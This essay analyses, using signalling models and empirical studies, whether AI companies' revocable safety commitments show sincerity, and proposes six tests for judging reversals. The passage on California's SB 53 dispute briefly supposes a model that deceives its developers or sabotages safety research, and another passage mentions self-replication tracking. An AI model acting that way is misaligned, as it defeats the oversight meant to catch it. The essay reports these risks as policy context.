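An observer also has to decide how much credit a long record of good conduct deserves. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. The person seeking trust benefits from building a reputation through reliable behavior, and may at some point benefit from exploiting it. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, pointed out that an enemy therefore has a reason to behave like a friend in order to have better opportunities later.

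In their example, a board fills a post, such as the chair of a trade union club, five times in a row. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each time. A more effective candidate is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-third chance that he shares its preferences. If it were filling the post only once, it would choose the safe candidate, because the other would be worth a third on average.

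With five rounds, an effective candidate who disagrees with the board has a reason to hide it. In office, he gets 3 from following his own policy and 2 from following the board's, but out of office he gets at most 1. In Salonen and Wiberg's equilibrium, the board hires him, and he follows its policy for the first three rounds whatever he wants. In the fourth round, a candidate who disagrees follows it half the time. In the fifth, he has no future rounds to protect, so he follows the policy he prefers.

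After three rounds of perfect conduct, the board is still one-third confident that the candidate agrees with it. Candidates who agree and candidates who disagree would have behaved the same way in those rounds, so the likelihood ratio was 1 each time. Good conduct in the fourth round raises the board's confidence to one half, because some candidates who disagree would have behaved badly by then.

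Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance lasted more than six years, but if an opportunistic company would also have kept it in most of those years, those years resemble the first three rounds. Observers should count the years in which Google gave up something it badly wanted in order to keep the pledge, and there are few clear examples.

In that example, every round matters equally, and the candidate reveals himself because the game is about to end. AI companies don't know when their last round will be. For them, the bigger change is that they now give up much more by holding back. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, analyzed relationships in which the stakes can grow. In their model, an adviser repeatedly gives information to someone, such as an investor, whose goals may secretly differ from the adviser's. Once the investor reveals that they do, the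 adviser stops giving useful information. If larger decisions lie ahead, an investor with different goals may therefore act against their own wishes early on to get honest advice later.

When the possible conflict of interest is large, both parties in this model do best by starting with small decisions and moving on to larger ones. The larger the conflict, the smaller the first decisions are and the faster they grow. The model is only loosely comparable to AI companies, because its parties choose how the stakes grow and can communicate for free. But the same incentive applies to AI companies. Suppose a ban costs a company $5 million a year while a reputation for safety is worth $50 million. Both types of company will keep the ban. If the market then grows until the ban costs $500 million a year, an opportunistic company will drop it, and observers will have had no warning in the earlier years.

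Even a sincere company that would give up $500 million for safety might not give up $50 billion. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do if restraint threatened its place among the leading developers.

Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarize the usual pattern in many models of this kind: someone builds trust early and then exploits it, which destroys trust from then on. AI companies have kept much of their credibility after reversals, and Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, suggest one reason. They extended Sobel's model to people, such as financial gurus, whose private information is unreliable. Because an honest guru is sometimes wrong, the public can't be sure that a bad tip was a lie, so a dishonest guru can mislead investors repeatedly without being fully found out.

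An AI company that drops a restraint can similarly say that the risks or the competition turned out differently from what it expected, and sometimes this will be true. Observers can still learn from a series of such explanations. If a sincere company would have made each of three changes with probability 70% and an opportunistic one with probability 90%, the three together lower confidence that the company is sincere from 67% to 48%, though each alone has a small effect. This assumes the explanations are independent. If one event, such as a change of government policy, led to all three changes, they should count as little more than one.

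Observers could also be too suspicious. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that an honest adviser may give false advice to avoid looking biased. His example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. If policymakers would see that conclusion as a sign of racism, the social scientist may recommend affirmative action anyway so that policymakers will listen to future advice. When advisers care enough about their reputations, their advice contains no information.

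If observers treated every reversal as a sign of bad faith, a sincere company might likewise keep a restraint that it had come to think useless or harmful. Keeping a restraint would then be weaker evidence of a company's motives. The pressure would still have some value, because Morris also found that concern for reputation makes biased advisers give less biased advice. That may satisfy a regulator who mainly wants companies to behave well, but an observer who wants to know which companies are sincere would have less evidence.

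### How the public judges leaders who back down

Bayes' rule describes how observers should respond to a reversal. Most experiments on how people actually respond concern political leaders. An audience cost is the support a leader loses by saying one thing and doing another. Fearon's idea of tying hands depends on such costs.

*Backing Out or Backing In*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, reports a survey experiment in which a president either threatened to enter a foreign conflict and then stayed out, or promised to stay out and then went in. The president lost support in both cases, but lost more after abandoning a threat. The researchers traced part of the difference to how people treated new information in the two situations.

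Google's and OpenAI's reversals on military work are more like a broken promise to stay out than an abandoned threat. The experiment suggests that the public punishes such reversals, but less than studies of abandoned threats would imply.

Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that Americans punished a president less for backing down when the president said that new information had changed the decision. This roughly matches the two-step calculation, since new information makes it more likely that a sincere leader would also have backed down. But voters often can't check what a president claims to have learned. Observers face the same problem when AI companies cite confidential tests or what they know about their competitors, so they should give such an explanation full weight only if they can check it.

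The public's anger may also have little to do with inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argued that when a leader threatens war and then backs down, some people may punish the leader for the inconsistency and others for having threatened war at all. A researcher who compares this leader only with one who never made a threat cannot separate the two reactions.

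It is easy to make the same mistake with AI companies. When a company drops a ban on military use, some critics are angry because it broke its word, and others would oppose its military work even if it had never had a ban. The size of a protest therefore doesn't measure how much people's confidence in the company's sincerity has fallen. A better measure would compare the protest with the reaction to a company that took the same contract but had never promised not to. In Anthropic's case the objections are easier to separate, because Mowshowitz and Oliver Habryka both criticized the company for breaking its promise but accepted that it was right to abandon the old policy.

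A competing account puts more weight on competence. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes research in which people cared more about whether a leader seemed competent than about how well the leader managed the country's reputation. The researchers concluded that earlier work had overestimated audience costs. Some criticism of Anthropic fits this account, such as Drake Thomas's statement that he and other employees had shown poor judgment by making the commitments look ironclad. That is a charge of incompetence more than bad faith. A company that makes promises it should have known it couldn't keep may be sincere, but it is still a poor judge of its own future behavior.

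These experiments concern presidents and foreign conflicts, so they are a better guide to the direction of people's reactions than to their size. The people who matter most to an AI company also differ from the general public. A researcher choosing between job offers, or an official drafting a law, may know the company's promises well and have a lot to lose by misjudging them.

### Moral stances and hypocrisy

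In *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017), participants read about politicians who had taken a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage, for either moral or practical reasons, and later changed their minds. Participants regarded moral stances as stronger commitments than practical ones, believed leaders shouldn't break them, and saw leaders who broke them as hypocrites.

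According to the University of Utah, leaders who take a moral stance look inspiring and persuasive at first, but look worse if they later change their minds. The researchers, quoted by Fradera, concluded that "moral talk is not cheap." If listeners punish a speaker for going back on a moral statement, the statement works more like a weak form of tying hands than like cheap talk.

A company's wording probably affects how much a later reversal hurts it. Google published its ban on weapons in a set of ethical principles, so people had reason to treat it as a moral commitment. Dario Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly practical. If Anthropic drops that limit when its models improve, its leaders will probably look less hypocritical than Google's did. However, a harsher reaction to a moral reversal isn't always justified. Observers have more reason to distrust the company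 only if the moral language made the restraint harder for a sincere company to drop.

Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that studies like this omit details people normally use to tell a genuine change of mind from pandering. A genuine change of mind isn't hypocritical, and leaders can take steps to show that theirs is genuine. This objection matters for AI companies because people observing an actual reversal usually have far more information than participants who read a short scenario. They can read Anthropic's change log, compare it with what employees said in 2023, and ask whether the company's reasons were already available when it made the promise.

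Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, explain the dislike of hypocrites in terms of signaling. In their account, people who condemn a behavior are also telling others, indirectly, that they don't engage in it. Hypocrites send this signal falsely. The researchers tested the idea in four studies:

1. People who condemned bad behavior came across as morally better.
2. Condemning the behavior was more convincing than saying directly that one behaves well.
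3. Participants judged hypocrites even more harshly than people who lied directly about their own conduct. In one scenario, a character who illegally downloaded music looked worse after condemning the practice than after denying having done it.
4. Participants were much more forgiving of "honest hypocrites," who condemned a behavior but admitted that they sometimes engaged in it.

The Association for Psychological Science reports that participants considered these honest hypocrites no worse than people who did the same thing without criticizing anyone.

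The hypocrites in these studies condemned others for breaking a rule that they broke themselves. A company that openly drops a restraint and stops asking for credit for it isn't doing that. The findings apply better to the months before a reversal, if the company is still benefiting from a promise its leaders are preparing to drop. Anthropic was in that position for part of 2025, when influential employees were already arguing for a policy without the central promise.

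The fourth study suggests that Anthropic could have avoided some of the later anger by saying earlier that it doubted it could keep the promise. It would also have received less credit in the meantime.

Anger at hypocrites may be useful even when it is a poor guide to an individual's motives. *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, a 2025 philosophy paper, argues that societies object to hypocrisy partly because they need moral signals to stay reliable. On that view, observers could reasonably criticize a company for breaking a promise even if they think a sincere company would also have broken it. The criticism would protect the value of future promises without requiring observers to think the company less sincere.

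### Corporate climate targets that disappeared

Experimenters tell participants that someone has reversed course, but outside the laboratory many people never find out. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined 1,041 companies that had set 2020 targets for cutting carbon emissions, using the companies' own reports to CDP, which collects climate data from businesses. They counted a target as "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it before disclosing the final outcome.

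| Outcome by 2021 | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 30.7% |

When 2020 arrived, for example, the airline Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

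Companies replaced some of the missing targets with more ambitious ones for later years, rather than abandoning them. On average, companies with missing targets cut emissions about as much as those that met their targets. But among the missing targets whose outcomes the researchers could check from disclosed emissions, 63% would have failed. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020.

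Companies that missed their targets seem to have faced almost no consequences. News organizations reported the failures of only three of the 88. The researchers found no significant effect on share prices, the tone of news coverage, environmental ratings or the number of shareholder proposals about the environment. But when companies first announced their targets, news coverage had become more favorable and their environmental ratings had risen. In terms of the two-step calculation, the media and the rating agencies updated their views when companies announced targets, but mostly did not update them again when companies missed those targets.

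The three companies that received coverage, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted in their own reports that they missed their targets. After articles about the failures, Kraft Heinz's shares fell about 6% and FedEx's about 4% relative to what the researchers would otherwise have expected. Both companies then faced shareholder proposals on the environment. Two companies are too few to establish an effect, but Jiang and colleagues worry that the public ends up punishing companies that are honest about failing more than those that hide it. They found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of these companies acknowledged the failure.

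Observers should give a company some credit for admitting a failure rather than staying silent, because an opportunistic company is more likely to hide one. Meta announced its exceptions for military users and Anthropic published a log of its changes, which made both easier to criticize than a company that quietly edits a page. If critics focus only on the reversals that companies explain, other companies will learn to explain less.

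The climate study also has limits. The companies chose to set targets and reported their own progress, and those with 2020 targets were larger and had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP. AI companies also get far more scrutiny. Reporters noticed within days that OpenAI had deleted its ban on military use, while hundreds of firms could let a climate target lapse without anyone noticing. In the climate study, companies that received more news coverage about emissions were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to let them disappear, though this doesn't prove that the coverage was the cause.

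People will probably notice if an AI company drops a famous promise, but they might miss the removal of a technical provision from a long safety framework. Few outsiders compare versions closely enough to notice a change like OpenAI's 2025 decision to stop tracking self-replication, and the rest will go on giving the companies credit for the older promises.

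## Whether a restraint that can be withdrawn can show sincerity

When a company drops a restraint, observers can lower their confidence that it is sincere. A skeptic would say that the restraint should never have raised their confidence in the first place. The argument has three premises:

1. An opportunistic company can adopt a restraint while it is cheap, and collect goodwill from employees, customers and officials.
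2. It can drop the restraint without much penalty once keeping it becomes expensive.
3. Observers know this.

The skeptic concludes that opportunistic companies adopt reversible restraints as readily as sincere ones do. If so, adoption would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and provide no evidence of sincerity.

### The price of leaving

Suppose a reputation for restraint is worth $5 million a quarter to an opportunistic company and the restraint costs it $2 million, so it gains $3 million a quarter. (These numbers are invented.) If the restraint becomes expensive after eight quarters and the company then drops it, the company has gained $24 million. A penalty for dropping the restraint, such as resignations, lost customers or a fine, would have to cost the company more than $24 million to discourage it from adopting the restraint in the first place.

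| When the restraint becomes expensive | Cost per quarter before then | Total gain before leaving | Penalty needed to deter imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After eight quarters | 2 | 24 | More than 24 |
| After two quarters | 2 | 6 | More than 6 |
| Immediately (it costs 6 from the start) | – | None | None |

In the last case, the company would lose 1 every quarter it kept the restraint, so it wouldn't adopt the restraint even if dropping it were free. The skeptic's first premise is therefore false for restraints that from the first day cost more than they earn in goodwill, as holding back a finished model often does.

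Companies usually don't know when keeping a restraint will become expensive. If this is equally likely to happen after two quarters or eight, an opportunistic company expects to gain 15, so a penalty above 15 is enough to deter it. Observers therefore learn more from a promise to pause if the company's next model might trigger the pause than if the danger is years away.

A penalty for leaving can deter opportunistic companies without deterring sincere ones. Suppose the penalty is 30 and a sincere company sees a 20% chance that it will one day have a good reason to leave. Its expected penalty is 6, so it would still be 18 ahead after eight quarters, not counting any value it places on safety. An opportunistic company that is certain to leave would end up 6 behind.

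The calculation assumes that keeping the restraint would also be very expensive. If an opportunistic company would lose only 10 in total by keeping it after the eighth quarter, the company would adopt the restraint and not withdraw it. The restraint would last, but observers would learn nothing from it about the company's motives.

Nobody has measured the penalties AI companies face for withdrawing a restraint, but they seem small. Anthropic raised $81 billion from investors about nine months after it ended its commitment to pause, and companies that missed their climate targets mostly faced no consequences. The second premise is therefore close to true for most of the restraints in these cases.

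### What happens if observers are skeptical

The skeptic's argument has a problem in its third premise. The gain of 24 depends on observers treating the restraint as a sign of sincerity. If they all decided that adoption showed nothing, they would give no goodwill for it, and an opportunistic company would have no reason to pay 2 a quarter. Only sincere companies would then adopt the restraint, so adoption would be excellent evidence of sincerity.

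The stable outcome lies between these extremes. Suppose goodwill is worth 5 a quarter if observers are certain that a company is sincere, and proportionally less if they are unsure. Observers start out 25% confident that a company is sincere, and every sincere company adopts the restraint. If half of the opportunistic companies adopt it too, observers should be 40% confident in a company that does. Its goodwill is then worth 2 a quarter, which is what the restraint costs, so opportunistic companies gain nothing by adopting or dropping it. Adoption has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of sincerity, even though a company can withdraw the restraint without penalty.

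The skeptic's conclusion does hold if observers are more trusting to begin with. If they start at 50%, goodwill is worth 2.5 a quarter even when every opportunistic company adopts the restraint, so all of them will adopt it and observers will learn nothing, as in Spence's example where everyone gets the diploma. A restraint that requires little sacrifice is least informative when people already trust the company.

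### Costs paid before the exit

What a company has already given up for a restraint remains evidence of sincerity after it withdraws, but sacrifices it has yet to make deserve less credit. People seem to recognize this. In Quek's experiment, respondents rated the believability of a country's threat from 0 to 6. When the country had already paid a high cost, the average rating was 4.27, compared with 3.42 when the signal was free. When the country would pay a high cost in installments, the average was 4.35, compared with 4.00 for a free signal, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

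Quek gives two reasons to discount installments: people care less about future costs, and the sender may stop paying. His respondents read that the country would pay, so the second reason probably had little effect on their answers. It should matter more for an AI company that can end a restraint whenever it wants.

Some installments are hard to escape because stopping costs more than continuing. A company could make a restraint similarly hard to drop by building it into its product. If it leaves data about dangerous pathogens out of a model's training, for example, it would have to train the model further to restore the missing knowledge, not just edit a web page.

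Observers also rarely see a company lose money only to prove its sincerity. Altman and Quek (2024) found almost no clear-cut sunk-cost signals between states. They argue that governments prefer to spend the money on something useful, such as improving their chances in a war. AI companies can also choose spending that is useful in itself. Better security, for example, protects the public and reassures corporate customers. To work out what a company sacrificed for safety, an observer has to subtract what it would have spent anyway.

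When a company could drop a burdensome restraint but keeps it, observers learn something about its motives that they could not learn if withdrawal were impossible. A larger penalty for withdrawing makes adoption better evidence of a company's motives, because fewer opportunistic companies will adopt the restraint. But the penalty also makes those that do adopt it more likely to keep it, so keeping it becomes weaker evidence. A regulator who mainly wants the restraint to last should prefer the larger penalty anyway.

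### Rigid promises and promises with a costly exit

Economists have studied a similar choice in monetary policy. A government that promises low inflation is later tempted to allow more, because unexpected inflation can temporarily raise output. Businesses and workers anticipate this and build inflation into wages and prices, so the country gets the inflation without the extra output. The government can solve this problem by giving control of monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but such a banker will do too little to soften a recession.

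In a standard model of this problem, the government does better if it can dismiss the central banker but would suffer some harm by doing so. In ordinary times dismissal isn't worth that harm, and the banker keeps inflation low. In an extreme slump dismissal would be worth it, so the banker gives in and allows more inflation. The promise of low inflation is still credible most of the time, because the banker departs from it only when keeping it would do the most damage.

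An AI company's promise could work the same way. If breaking the promise costs $1 billion, the company will keep it when breaking it would earn $200 million, but can still break it in an emergency that makes keeping it seriously harmful. However, the penalty only deters the company from breaking its promise for small reasons, whether good or bad. The company's largest reason may be a market worth $10 billion, and a penalty high enough to outweigh that might also stop the company from breaking the promise when it should.

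Expectations can also undermine a promise that can be withdrawn. Governments that peg their currency but may change the peg in a crisis have this problem, because investors who expect a change can help cause it. Suppose a restraint costs an opportunistic company 4 a quarter, and the resulting goodwill is worth 5 while observers expect the restraint to last but 3 once they expect it to end. The company will keep the restraint in the first case and drop it in the second, so observers will be right whichever they expect.

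Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite that removed Anthropic's commitment to pause, thinks companies often make rigid promises before they know enough. A badly chosen promise can push a company toward the wrong action, or toward one that hurts its business a lot and reduces risk only a little. He expects promises that do the latter to cause a backlash against safety measures, so he looks for the most risk reduction for a given amount of harm to the business.

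A written standard can draw effort toward whatever satisfies it. In one of Karnofsky's examples, Anthropic concentrated on a few information security measures to meet a standard in its old policy, particularly limits on how much data could leave its systems at once. Karnofsky thinks the standard usefully pushed the company to expand its security work, but he has mixed feelings about the emphasis on those measures.

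He also believes a company should sometimes pause alone, and has a private document about when. He doubts he could turn it into precise rules, because the answer depends on things like the political environment and who would find the evidence of danger convincing. This is a reasonable worry, but outsiders wouldn't know if Anthropic ignored a private document, so the company would face no outside penalty for doing so.

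Waiting can be useful because it lets a company make a better promise next year instead of making a bad one now and having to keep it or accept a penalty for withdrawing. But by next year the company will also know more about how burdensome the promise would be. An opportunistic company could use its ignorance as an excuse to wait until this was clear, and then decline to make the promise.

Oliver Habryka objects that a promise the company can change at any time is not a commitment. In his view, whether Anthropic would pause depended most on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, and the policy never listed that condition.

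If you promise to help a friend move, only your friend can release you from the promise. When a company publishes a safety framework for the whole world, nobody in particular has the power to refuse to release it. Habryka is therefore right that a promise doesn't bind a company that can amend it without losing anything. But if amending the promise would hurt the company, the promise does bind it, until the company would gain more than it loses by abandoning the promise.

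Karnofsky's argument gives companies reason to choose their promises carefully and to allow for mistakes, but it doesn't show that they should be able to withdraw those promises without penalty. A company could make firm promises about what it already knows how to do, such as keeping its existing safeguards, and accept a substantial penalty for weakening promises it is less sure it can keep.

### California's SB 53

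California has made some of these promises legally binding. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The maximum penalty for failing to follow the framework is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). By comparison, the contract Anthropic risked when it refused the Pentagon's terms was worth $200 million.

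The law penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, but the company can still change the framework without approval or advance notice. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but doesn't require the justification to be a good one.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first public dispute under the law, over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model the company had rated high for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them.

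OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested it couldn't. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI disagreed that the wording was ambiguous and said OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. On his account, OpenAI could have avoided the problem by editing the framework first. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, similarly said the law demands little, since a company may choose its own plan and change it "as needed."

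SB 53 was in force when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, and the company published its reasons immediately. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has a separate framework for meeting its legal obligations. A company may therefore make a promise in its best-known policy and leave it out of the document the law requires it to follow.

The law would have protected OpenAI's ban on military use or Google's pledge on weapons even less. It covers catastrophic risks, which it defines to exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

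SB 53 makes it harder to weaken a framework without anyone noticing. A company can't lawfully stay silent about a material change, as OpenAI did when it changed its military ban. It also can't retaliate against employees responsible for managing the most serious risks for reporting a violation to the attorney general with reasonable cause. These rules help observers distinguish companies that keep their promises from those that only appear to.

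### Audits and the European code

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The verification is still weak. Before Illinois enacted its own law, the law firm Akerman wrote that neither California nor New York, which has a similar law, had a clear way to check whether developers followed their frameworks. Illinois will require independent audits under a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

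An auditor can find out whether a company broke its rule, but the company still writes the rule. One argument for leaving it that way is that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, which is why AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. This resembles Karnofsky's worry about making promises in ignorance, except that it concerns legislators writing rules.

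The EU Code of Practice, which gives AI companies a way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, comes closer to a commitment to pause. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. A company that concluded otherwise would have to stop, whatever its competitors were doing. But each company judges the risks largely by the methods in its own framework, so it could still avoid stopping by revising what it considers acceptable. It would have to defend the revision to European regulators, which is a stronger check than defending it in a blog post.

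### Contracts, evaluators and advance notice

A contract, which one side can't change alone, can solve Habryka's problem only if the other side wants the restraint to last. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's two limits removed, so Anthropic could have ended them at any time by agreeing. DeepMind's founders wanted Google to keep its promise about military use, but they were poorly placed to enforce it because they had sold their company to Google and worked there.

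A better counterparty would be an independent organization that benefits when the company keeps its word. The company could deposit a large sum with that organization and lose the money if it weakened a particular safeguard. In the example above, a deposit of 25 would deter an opportunistic company that planned to leave after eight quarters. A sincere company might also hesitate, unless the contract let a neutral party return the money when the company had a good reason for leaving.

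Outside evaluators make it harder to break a promise secretly. Anthropic has agreed to admit evaluators, and Amodei wants them to check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Evaluators with employee-like access might also learn long before the public that managers were planning to weaken a policy. But they couldn't stop the change, and Anthropic can withdraw their access unless a law or contract prevents it.

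Companies could also promise to announce changes in advance. Suppose a restraint has come to cost a company 15 a quarter, and goodwill disappears as soon as the company announces that it will drop the restraint. If it has to keep the restraint for two more quarters, it loses 30, which is more than the 24 it gained by adopting it. The notice period works as a penalty that grows with the cost of the restraint. It also gives employees time to leave and legislators time to respond.

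A promise to give notice before withdrawing a restraint works only if the company can't shorten the notice period first. The same notice would have to apply to changes to the promise itself, and someone outside the company would need the power to enforce it. Because a company might need to abandon a harmful rule within days, an outside body could have the authority to waive the notice in emergencies.

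| Device | What it binds the company to do | Whether the company can still rewrite its own rule |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Follow its published framework and justify material changes | Yes, without approval or warning |
| Illinois audits | Let outsiders check whether it follows its framework | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable | Largely, by revising how it judges them |
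| Contract | Keep the agreed terms | Only if the other side consents |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing by themselves, but they can expose a breach | Yes |
| Enforceable advance notice | Keep the old rule until the notice period ends | Yes, after a delay |

A legislature could remove a company's freedom to withdraw its restraints by setting the safety standard itself. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that no rule in California sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification and embedded auditors. These measures would check companies more closely but wouldn't necessarily set such a standard.

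If a law required such a restraint, obeying it would reveal little about a company's motives, because an opportunistic company would also want to avoid punishment. Observers could learn more from which companies had supported the law while it could still fail. Even that evidence would be limited, since a law that binds every competitor puts each company at less of a disadvantage than a promise it keeps alone.

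## How to tell justified updating from abandonment

Where no law or contract stops a company from dropping a restraint, observers have to judge its reasons. A reversal is justified updating if a sincere company would have made it too. But observers can't watch a sincere company face the same decision, so they need questions they can answer from the public record. Philosophers have studied a similar problem in people who make resolutions and later find reasons to drop them.

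### Resolutions and foreseen temptation

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton distinguishes resolutions from ordinary intentions. If you plan to eat at one restaurant and then go to another because you now prefer it, you are at worst fickle. You make a resolution because you expect to want something else later and worry that you will give in. In one of Holton's examples, someone decides to work this evening, knowing that other things will look more attractive by then, so they learn nothing new when that happens. Holton therefore defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the desires it was supposed to defeat.

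A company that promises to give up sales for safety knows that it will later want those sales and that competitors will take some of them. If it didn't expect this, it would hardly need to promise anything. So commercial pressure can't by itself justify dropping the restraint later.

Holton allows exceptions. If you resolve to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and after one day your thirst is far worse than you imagined, it would be stubborn to carry on. An AI company could similarly say that it never imagined how much money it would be turning down. But companies adopted these restraints to prevent serious harm, which is a much stronger reason than curiosity. The market also grew largely because models became more capable, which made many of the dangers worse and so strengthened the reason for keeping the restraints.

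A more important exception is that you can drop a resolution without being weak-willed if you become convinced it rested on a mistake, even if your new belief is unreasonable. Holton adds that the belief must not have been produced by the temptation you had resolved to resist. A smoker who badly wants a cigarette may sincerely conclude that one more will do no harm. AI executives can also sincerely believe an argument they would never have accepted without the commercial pressure.

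Holton also separates reconsidering a resolution from revising it. In his view, a resolution gives you a strong reason not to reopen the question merely because you feel tempted. Once you have reopened it, the resolution is only one consideration among many. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wanted people to judge changes to Anthropic's policy on their merits, without presuming that any loosening is bad. Holton's account supports him if the company had a good reason to reopen the question. If it reopened the question because the promise had become hard to keep, observers have reason to be suspicious before they hear its arguments.

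Holton applies his account to a puzzle by Gregory Kavka that resembles the position of an AI company after it makes a pledge. Someone offers you a fortune if you intend to drink a toxin that will make you ill for a day. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you receive the money before it is time to drink. Once you have the money, drinking can only hurt you. The company likewise gets much of the goodwill at the start, and by the time the pledge becomes hard to keep, it has already hired the people who admired the pledge.

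Holton thinks that anyone who reconsiders after getting the money should decide not to drink the toxin. But he suggests that people who constantly received such offers could benefit from a habit of not reconsidering. AI companies are closer to the second case because they make many promises to the same people.

A company could try to create such a habit by adopting a rule against reopening its promises. Holton later proposed that individuals do something similar by forming a second intention not to let the first one be deflected. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can weaken the second intention as easily as the first. Executives who want to drop a promise will also want to drop the rule that protects it, so outsiders need tests that don't depend on the company's self-control.

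### Six tests

Holton's account and the likelihood ratio together suggest six questions to ask about a reversal:

1. Was the reason new, or could the company have foreseen it when it adopted the restraint?
2. Does the reason bear on the restraint's purpose?
3. Had the company stated beforehand when it would lift the restraint?
4. Did it announce the change before it needed it?
5. Did it replace the restraint with something of comparable cost?
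6. Does it also tighten its rules when the evidence points that way?

A question is useful only if its answer tends to differ between sincere and opportunistic companies. An opportunistic company drops an expensive restraint whether or not it has learned something that undermines it, while a sincere one usually drops it only if it has. Take the earlier example of an observer who is 67% confident that a company that adopted a restraint is sincere. Suppose an opportunistic company would drop the restraint with probability 90% with or without such a reason, and a sincere one with probability 80% with a reason but only 10% without. If the company then drops the restraint, the observer's confidence falls to 64% if it had a reason and to 18% if it didn't.

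A leak gave Stability AI a new reason to release the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. In 2022 the company offered access to a hosted version before releasing the weights, but they leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). After the leak, withholding the weights could no longer prevent people from obtaining the model.

A justified update rests on a reason that bears on the restraint's purpose. Observers can check this by asking whether the company would still want to drop the restraint if keeping it cost nothing. A company that finds its safety filter doesn't stop anyone would still remove it, while a company that only wants to win a large customer would keep it. Competition can supply either kind of reason. It can mean that a company's refusal no longer prevents any harm, which bears on the purpose. Losing customers to rivals doesn't,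 unless the company can show that its own success makes the world safer. Any company can claim that about nearly any restraint, so observers should ask for evidence.

A company that says in advance when it will lift a restraint has to choose the conditions before it knows which excuse it will want. This reduces an opportunistic company's options, while a sincere company loses little. Stating the conditions in advance also makes it legitimate to act on an event that everyone expected. For example, a company that says it will withhold a model until others can build one can release the model when they do. The conditions have to be specific enough that they might never be met, so describing a policy as a "living document" doesn't count as stating them.

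The timing of a reversal's announcement matters because an opportunistic company gains by waiting. It can collect goodwill for the restraint until the last moment, and if the restraint never becomes inconvenient, it may never have to admit that it would have dropped it. A company that announces early gives up that goodwill and gives people time to object. Early notice is weaker evidence of good faith if the company could see that the restraint was about to block a product.

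A company's replacement for a dropped safeguard helps show whether it still cares about the safeguard's purpose. If a sincere company finds that one safeguard doesn't work, it will usually put the effort into another. An opportunistic company wants to keep what it saved, though it may adopt an easy replacement for the sake of appearances. Observers should compare how much the two measures demand of the company, as well as how useful the new one sounds. An easier replacement isn't conclusive evidence of opportunism, because a sincere company might choose one that works just as well.

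Finally, a company that follows the evidence should sometimes end up with stricter rules. Suppose that 40% of a sincere company's important revisions tighten its rules, compared with 10% of an opportunistic company's. Four important revisions that all loosen the rules would lower an observer's confidence that the company is sincere from 67% to 28%, and one important tightening would then raise it to 61%. Minor tightenings shouldn't count for much, because a company can easily add a dozen of them to a change log.

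Observers shouldn't treat the six answers as independent evidence. For example, a company with a genuinely new reason for a change will often find it easy to announce the change early, so giving both answers full weight would give the company too much credit.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI lifted an early restraint in 2019 and carried out much of the process in public. That February, it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) warned that people could use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, its training code and its dataset.

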